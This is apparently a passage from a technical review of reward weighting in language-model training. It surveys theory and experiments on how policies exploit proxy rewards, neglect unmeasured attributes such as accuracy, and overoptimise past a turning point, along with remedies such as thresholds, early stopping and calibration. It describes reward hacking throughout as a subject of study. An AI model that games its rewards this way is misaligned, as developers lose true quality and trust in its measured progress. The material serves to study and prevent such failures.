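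The forecast needs care when the new model reduces the reward for something the policy already does often, as a correction for an exploit does. In the paper's experiments, such changes moved the policy further from its starting point, and 30-step trial runs ranked them incorrectly. The paper therefore recommends tracking KL after the switch and repeating the calculation at a later checkpoint.

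## Under what conditions does reweighting work?

Retraining can fix a reward that measures its target badly. But even when every reward is accurate, training can lower quality if something that matters has no reward.

As an illustration, suppose the quality of an answer depends on its clarity, thoroughness and accuracy, and the policy has one unit of effort to divide among them. If the efforts are a, b and c, quality is

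Q = √a + √b + √c.

The developer can measure clarity and thoroughness exactly, and rewards them with √a and √b, but has no measure of accuracy. The square roots make each extra bit of effort on an attribute worth less than the last. Training on the sum of the two rewards moves effort away from accuracy.

| Clarity | Thoroughness | Accuracy | Total reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 1.67 |
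| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.15 | 1.73 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.34 | 1.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

No positive weights on the two rewards prevent the decline. Moving a little effort from accuracy to clarity always raises the weighted total, so training continues until no effort goes to accuracy. With weights w₁ and w₂, the final quality is (w₁ + w₂)/√(w₁² + w₂²). This is highest when the weights are equal, at 1.41, and falls to 1.26 with weights of 3 and 1. Changing the weights during training doesn't help either, because the same shift in effort still raises the total at every step.

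Thresholds can prevent the decline if training also keeps the policy near its starting point. Suppose training requires an effort of at least one third on both clarity and thoroughness, and otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to where it began. The policy then stops at equal thirds, where quality is highest. The thresholds alone would not be enough, since efforts of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 also satisfy them. They must also be set at the right level. If they were 0.45 each, quality would end slightly below its starting value.

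### Incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves general versions of these results. In its model, a person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together. The person gives a robot, which stands for any AI system, a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as it can.

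If this process settles, every unrewarded attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower one slightly, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute and raise the proxy further.

How much harm this does depends on how low the unrewarded attributes can go. In the illustration, effort can't fall below zero, so with equal weights quality never drops below 1.41. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility eventually falls without limit, whichever incomplete proxy the person chose, if an unrewarded attribute can fall far enough and if pushing any attribute to an extreme makes the state of the world either impossible or bad. They also show that the condition on extremes is necessary, because without it the robot could maximise some incomplete proxy while utility kept returning to a fixed level.

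Diminishing returns usually produce this situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resources. In the illustration, an attribute with effort e has sensitivity 1/(2√e), so the starting values are 1.12 each for clarity and thoroughness and 0.65 for accuracy. Moving effort from accuracy to the other two therefore raises utility at first. When each attribute gets a third of the effort, all three sensitivities are 0.87, and moving more effort away from accuracy lowers utility.

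They then consider two remedies. The first is to forbid the robot from changing any unrewarded attribute, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the illustration, this would hold accuracy at 0.6 and leave the other two attributes with only the 0.4 they already have. Quality would stay at 1.67, which avoids the loss but also misses the improvement to 1.73.

The second remedy is to let the person update the proxy at regular intervals. This can't help if the robot may wreck an unrewarded attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, because the person's safest choice is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, one that sacrifices unrewarded attributes only to free resources for rewarded ones. If the person always rewards the most sensitive attributes, utility is guaranteed to rise while the robot stays close enough to the state in which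 the person chose them. In the illustration, rewarding clarity and thoroughness is right until each of the three attributes gets a third of the effort.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each update, the person rewards the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the others fixed. Suppose the efforts on clarity, thoroughness and accuracy start at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Rewarding clarity and accuracy changes them to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, with a quality of 1.71. Rewarding thoroughness and accuracy next gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, with a quality of 1.73. With further rounds, the efforts approach one third each.

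This is the closest theory comes to justifying adaptive weights, but it assumes much more knowledge than a developer has. The person in the model can reward accuracy when necessary and knows how much each attribute is currently worth. A developer using a rule that divides weight between clarity and thoroughness can't reward accuracy and doesn't know what each attribute is currently worth.

### The angle between proxy and true reward

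A proxy can also be wrong about attributes it does include. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) study this for any task with a finite number of states and actions. They represent a policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The policy's average reward is the dot product of this list with the list of rewards. A reward is therefore a direction in the space of policies, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat sides.

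They measure a proxy's error by the angle between its direction and that of the true reward, after removing any part of either reward that no policy can affect. An angle of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies identically. If the angle is below 90 degrees and the policy starts inside the solid, moving straight towards higher proxy reward also raises the true reward. When the policy reaches a wall of the solid, it can keep raising the proxy only by sliding along the wall, which may lower the true reward.

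In a two-dimensional example of the turn, the policy starts at (0, 0) and neither coordinate can exceed 1. The proxy reward is x + 3y and the true reward is −x + 3y, so the angle between their gradients is about 37 degrees.

| Position | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 0 | 0 |
| (0.33, 1), at the wall | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| (1, 1), after sliding along the wall | 4.00 | 2.00 |

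Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Let θ be the largest angle that the developer thinks possible, and let |R| be the length of the proxy's direction. Training should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance moved falls below

|R| sin θ.

In the example, |R| is 3.16 and sin θ is 0.6, so the limit is about 1.90. The proxy gains 3.16 per unit on the way to the wall but only 1 per unit along the wall, so the rule stops training when it reaches the wall, where the true reward peaks.

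Under the rule, if the proxy reward has almost stopped rising but the policy is still changing, further training may be lowering true quality. How flat the reward curve must be before this is a risk depends on the angle, which can't be determined from the curve.

Early stopping can miss improvements because it guards against every possible true reward within the angle. In the example, 2.6x + 1.8y lies 37 degrees from the proxy on the other side. If that were the true reward, sliding along the wall would have raised it from 2.67 to 4.40, but early stopping would have prevented this increase.

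Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory on small simulated tasks, such as moving around a grid. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their 30,400 measurements. Early stopping prevented this decline every time, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of task. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. They recommend the method where avoiding a decline is essential.

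Applying the rule to a language model would be difficult. Estimating how often the model takes each action in every possible context takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. The angle also counts all contexts equally, however rarely they occur. A proxy could agree with true quality on almost all of the initial policy's responses and still be badly wrong about responses that appear later in training. A developer who estimated the angle from early responses would then set θ too low, and the rule might give no protection.

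If rewards are represented as vectors, reweighting turns the proxy towards one component reward or another. If true quality depends equally on three attributes and only two have rewards, the best weights still leave an angle of about 35 degrees between the proxy and true quality.

### Five conditions

These results, together with the experiments on language models, suggest that reweighting improves true quality when:

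1. the rewards together cover what matters
2. their errors differ
3. each reward still tracks quality for the responses that the policy now writes
4. some measurement of true quality shows where raising a reward starts to do harm
5. the weights change slowly enough for the policy to respond.

### Covering what matters

The theorems on incomplete objectives support this condition most directly, but they describe a robot that cares only about its proxy. A language model also has habits from earlier training. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this. If w is an attribute's true importance and r is its weight in the reward, the policy behaves as if the attribute's weight were

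λr + (1 − λ)w,

where λ is the share of its behaviour that the evaluation drives. For an attribute that the evaluation misses, r is zero. They prove that such attributes never get more effort than they should, and that they get less if effort works equally well on every attribute.

In the illustration, suppose λ is 0.5 and every r and w is 1, except that accuracy has no reward. The effective weights are then 1, 1 and 0.5, and the optimal efforts are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. Accuracy still gets some effort, but quality is only 1.67, no better than at the start.

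Weakening both rewards helps. If each r falls to 0.2, the efforts become 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26, and quality rises to 1.73. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) takes this lesson from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that it can be better to pay less for a task that is easy to measure, so that workers don't neglect one that is hard to measure. The paper's example is driving, where a designer can easily reward a fast and safe arrival but not consideration for other drivers. The headroom rule SA-MRPO can't weaken all its rewards this way, because it rescales every update to the usual size.

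The medical rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues failed this condition, since they gave little weight to errors, and correctness fell.

Wang and Huang argue that checks cover a smaller share of quality as systems use more tools, because each pair of interacting tools adds something new to check. If half of all pairs interact, 10 tools have about 32 aspects of quality and 100 tools have 2,575. Three checks per tool would cover about 92 per cent of these aspects with 10 tools but only 12 per cent with 100. The argument is weaker where one check on the final result, such as whether a program works, covers many interactions at once.

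### Errors that differ

Reweighting can't correct an error that every reward shares, but if the errors differ, combining the rewards cancels some of them.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate how much. In their example, m scorers choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each scorer's margin in favour of the right answer follows a bell curve with mean 1 and variance σ², and the margins of any two scorers have a correlation of η. With the best weights, the pooled scorers are right with probability

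Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If σ² is 1, one scorer is right 84 per cent of the time. Four independent scorers are right 98 per cent of the time, but four with a correlation of 0.5 are right only 90 per cent of the time, and adding more of these correlated scorers cannot raise that above 92 per cent.

The best weights also depend on the correlations between the scorers' margins. Suppose three scorers are equally good, but the margins of two of them have a correlation of 0.8. Those two should each get a weight of 0.56, and the independent one a weight of 1. A rule based on headroom or spread doesn't use correlations, so it would give all three the same weight if their averages and spreads were equal.

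Even when the proxy rewards have different errors, reweighting can fail if the rule shifts weight for the wrong reason. A headroom rule moves weight away from a reward that the policy has exploited, but the policy may then exploit flaws in the reward that gains weight.

### Tracking quality where the policy is now

A reward that was accurate at the start can become misleading as the policy moves. The guarantee for updated proxies therefore holds only near the state in which the person chose the attributes. In the geometric account, the true reward is certain to rise only until the policy reaches the first wall.

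Headroom rules fail badly when this condition doesn't hold. Suppose a helpfulness reward has a proxy point of 0.60 and now averages 0.65, while a formatting reward averages 0.90 and still tracks quality. Headroom is 0.35 for helpfulness and 0.10 for formatting. With γ = 0.75, SA-MRPO multiplies the weight on helpfulness by about 2.6 relative to formatting, even though helpfulness is past its proxy point and training should stop raising it.

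A KL penalty helps maintain the condition by keeping the policy close to the reward model's training data, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes. But heavy-tailed errors make the penalty less reliable, and it doesn't show when a particular reward has passed its proxy point.

### Locating the turning point

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a theorem for methods in which one number sets the strength of optimisation, such as n in best-of-n. Under the theorem's conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as that number grows, which would make the turning point easy to find. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to find it.

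Suppose x is a response's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and its true quality is x − x¹⁰. Quality then rises until about the 77th percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The average quality of best-of-n is

9n / ((n + 1)(n + 10)),

which is 0.41 at n = 1, 0.52 at n = 3, 0.41 at n = 10 and 0.08 at n = 100. A developer could find the peak by measuring true quality at a few values of n.

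The theorem is too broad in claiming this for any bounded measure of true quality. For example, if quality were x − x¹⁰ + x¹⁰⁰, it would recover at the very highest proxy scores. The average would then peak at 0.55 at n = 4, fall to 0.45 near n = 27 and climb back to 0.58 at n = 100. The average is guaranteed to change direction at most once if quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. If a developer doubts that this condition holds, they should also measure well beyond the first peak.

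Following quality during training is harder, but a separate evaluation seems worthwhile. In simulations, *EvalStop* stopped training runs when their scores on separate tasks indicated overoptimisation. Of the runs it stopped, 98 per cent were overoptimising, and it stopped only 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones. The paper also tested two simpler rules, stopping at a fixed point in training and stopping when the training loss reached a plateau. These either stopped far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many bad ones. *EvalStop* has not yet been validated on records of real training.

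An indirect signal may sometimes be enough to decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector for this purpose with Llama2-7B, and GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than one trained to the end with a KL penalty. However, a detector like this can't indicate which of several rewards deserves more weight.

### Calibrating weights with gold answers

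A more direct approach is to choose the weights that give the best true quality on a small calibration set. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino do this in SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), which selects responses without training the policy. One language model writes several candidate answers, several models score each candidate, and the system picks one using a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers adjust the weights to raise the average gold reward of the selected answers on the calibration questions.

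In their main test, the researchers had four small language models score solutions to school mathematics problems by how likely each model was to write them. The gold reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers calibrated on 200 problems and tested on another 1,119. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over different numbers of candidates.

| Model writing the candidates | No selection | Equal weights | Best simple rule | Calibrated weights |
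|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibration beat equal weights by 5 to 10 points for the three weaker writers and made no difference for the strongest. Much of the gain came from learning which scorer to trust. For the two weakest writers, calibration relied mainly on Phi-3.5-mini, the best model of the four. The best simple rule, which used either one model's score or the plain sum of all four, came within about 3 points of calibration.

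A second test varied the accuracy of the proxy reward on multiple-choice science questions with pictures. A vision model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 66.1 per cent correctly by itself. Following the proxy alone was only as accurate as the proxy, so a poor proxy greatly reduced accuracy. The calibrated combination generally did better than either. When the proxy was right less than about 40 per cent of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, calibration gave it a negative weight, so its preference for an answer counted against that answer. A headroom rule can't do this because its weights are never negative.

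These results support using gold measurements to set weights, but in both tests a program could check the answers. The method needs a gold score for every candidate, so without such a program, 200 problems with 200 candidates each would require 40,000 human judgements. The policy was also fixed in both tests. During training the policy changes, and weights that suit its current responses may not suit later ones, so a developer would have to recalibrate repeatedly.

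### How fast the weights should change

The case for changing the weights slowly has the least direct support. The nearest theorem, from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, instead limits how slow the updates can be, since it requires the person to update the proxy before the robot moves too far.

A simple model shows why speed matters when a weight builds up over time, as a Lagrange multiplier does. At each step, let the reward close a fraction p of the gap between its current average and the average that its present weight would eventually produce. Let that eventual average rise by one point for each point of weight, and let the weight rise by q times the reward's shortfall from its threshold. The reward then settles without oscillating only if

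q ≤ p/4.

If p is 0.2, q can be at most 0.05 for the reward to settle without swinging around its threshold. With q at 0.5, the reward completes a swing about every 20 steps, and each swing is about a third of the size of the one before. If q is above 1, the swings grow.

A multiplier that responds more slowly is not always better. Moskovitz and colleagues had to bound their multipliers to keep them stable, but in a later test the bounding function made the multiplier respond too slowly.

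SAW and SA-MRPO avoid this kind of oscillation because their weights don't accumulate from batch to batch, and they improved results in several tests even though their weights could change at every step. The condition is therefore strictly required only for weights that accumulate. Averaging the measurements over several batches would protect the weights from a single unusual batch, but it would also delay their response.

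### Matching the response to the cause of a plateau

Reweighting by headroom is appropriate for only one of the four common causes of a plateau. Distinguishing the last two causes from the first usually requires a measurement from outside training.

| Cause | Typical signs | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Mastered objective | The reward is near its upper bound, responses to the same prompt score alike, and separate evaluations show no decline | Move weight to rewards with headroom, and keep a threshold on the mastered one so that it doesn't slip back |
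| Conflict between objectives | Scores still vary within each group, and one reward falls when another rises | Decide which trade-off is acceptable and set it with thresholds or fixed weights |
| Missing objective | The rewards are high or rising, but reviewers find a decline in something that none of them measures | Add a reward for it; until then, weaken the existing rewards or keep the policy closer to its starting point |
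| Proxy past its turning point | The proxy is flat or rising while a gold measurement of the same quality falls | Return the reward to its proxy point, go back to an earlier version of the policy, or retrain the reward model on current responses |
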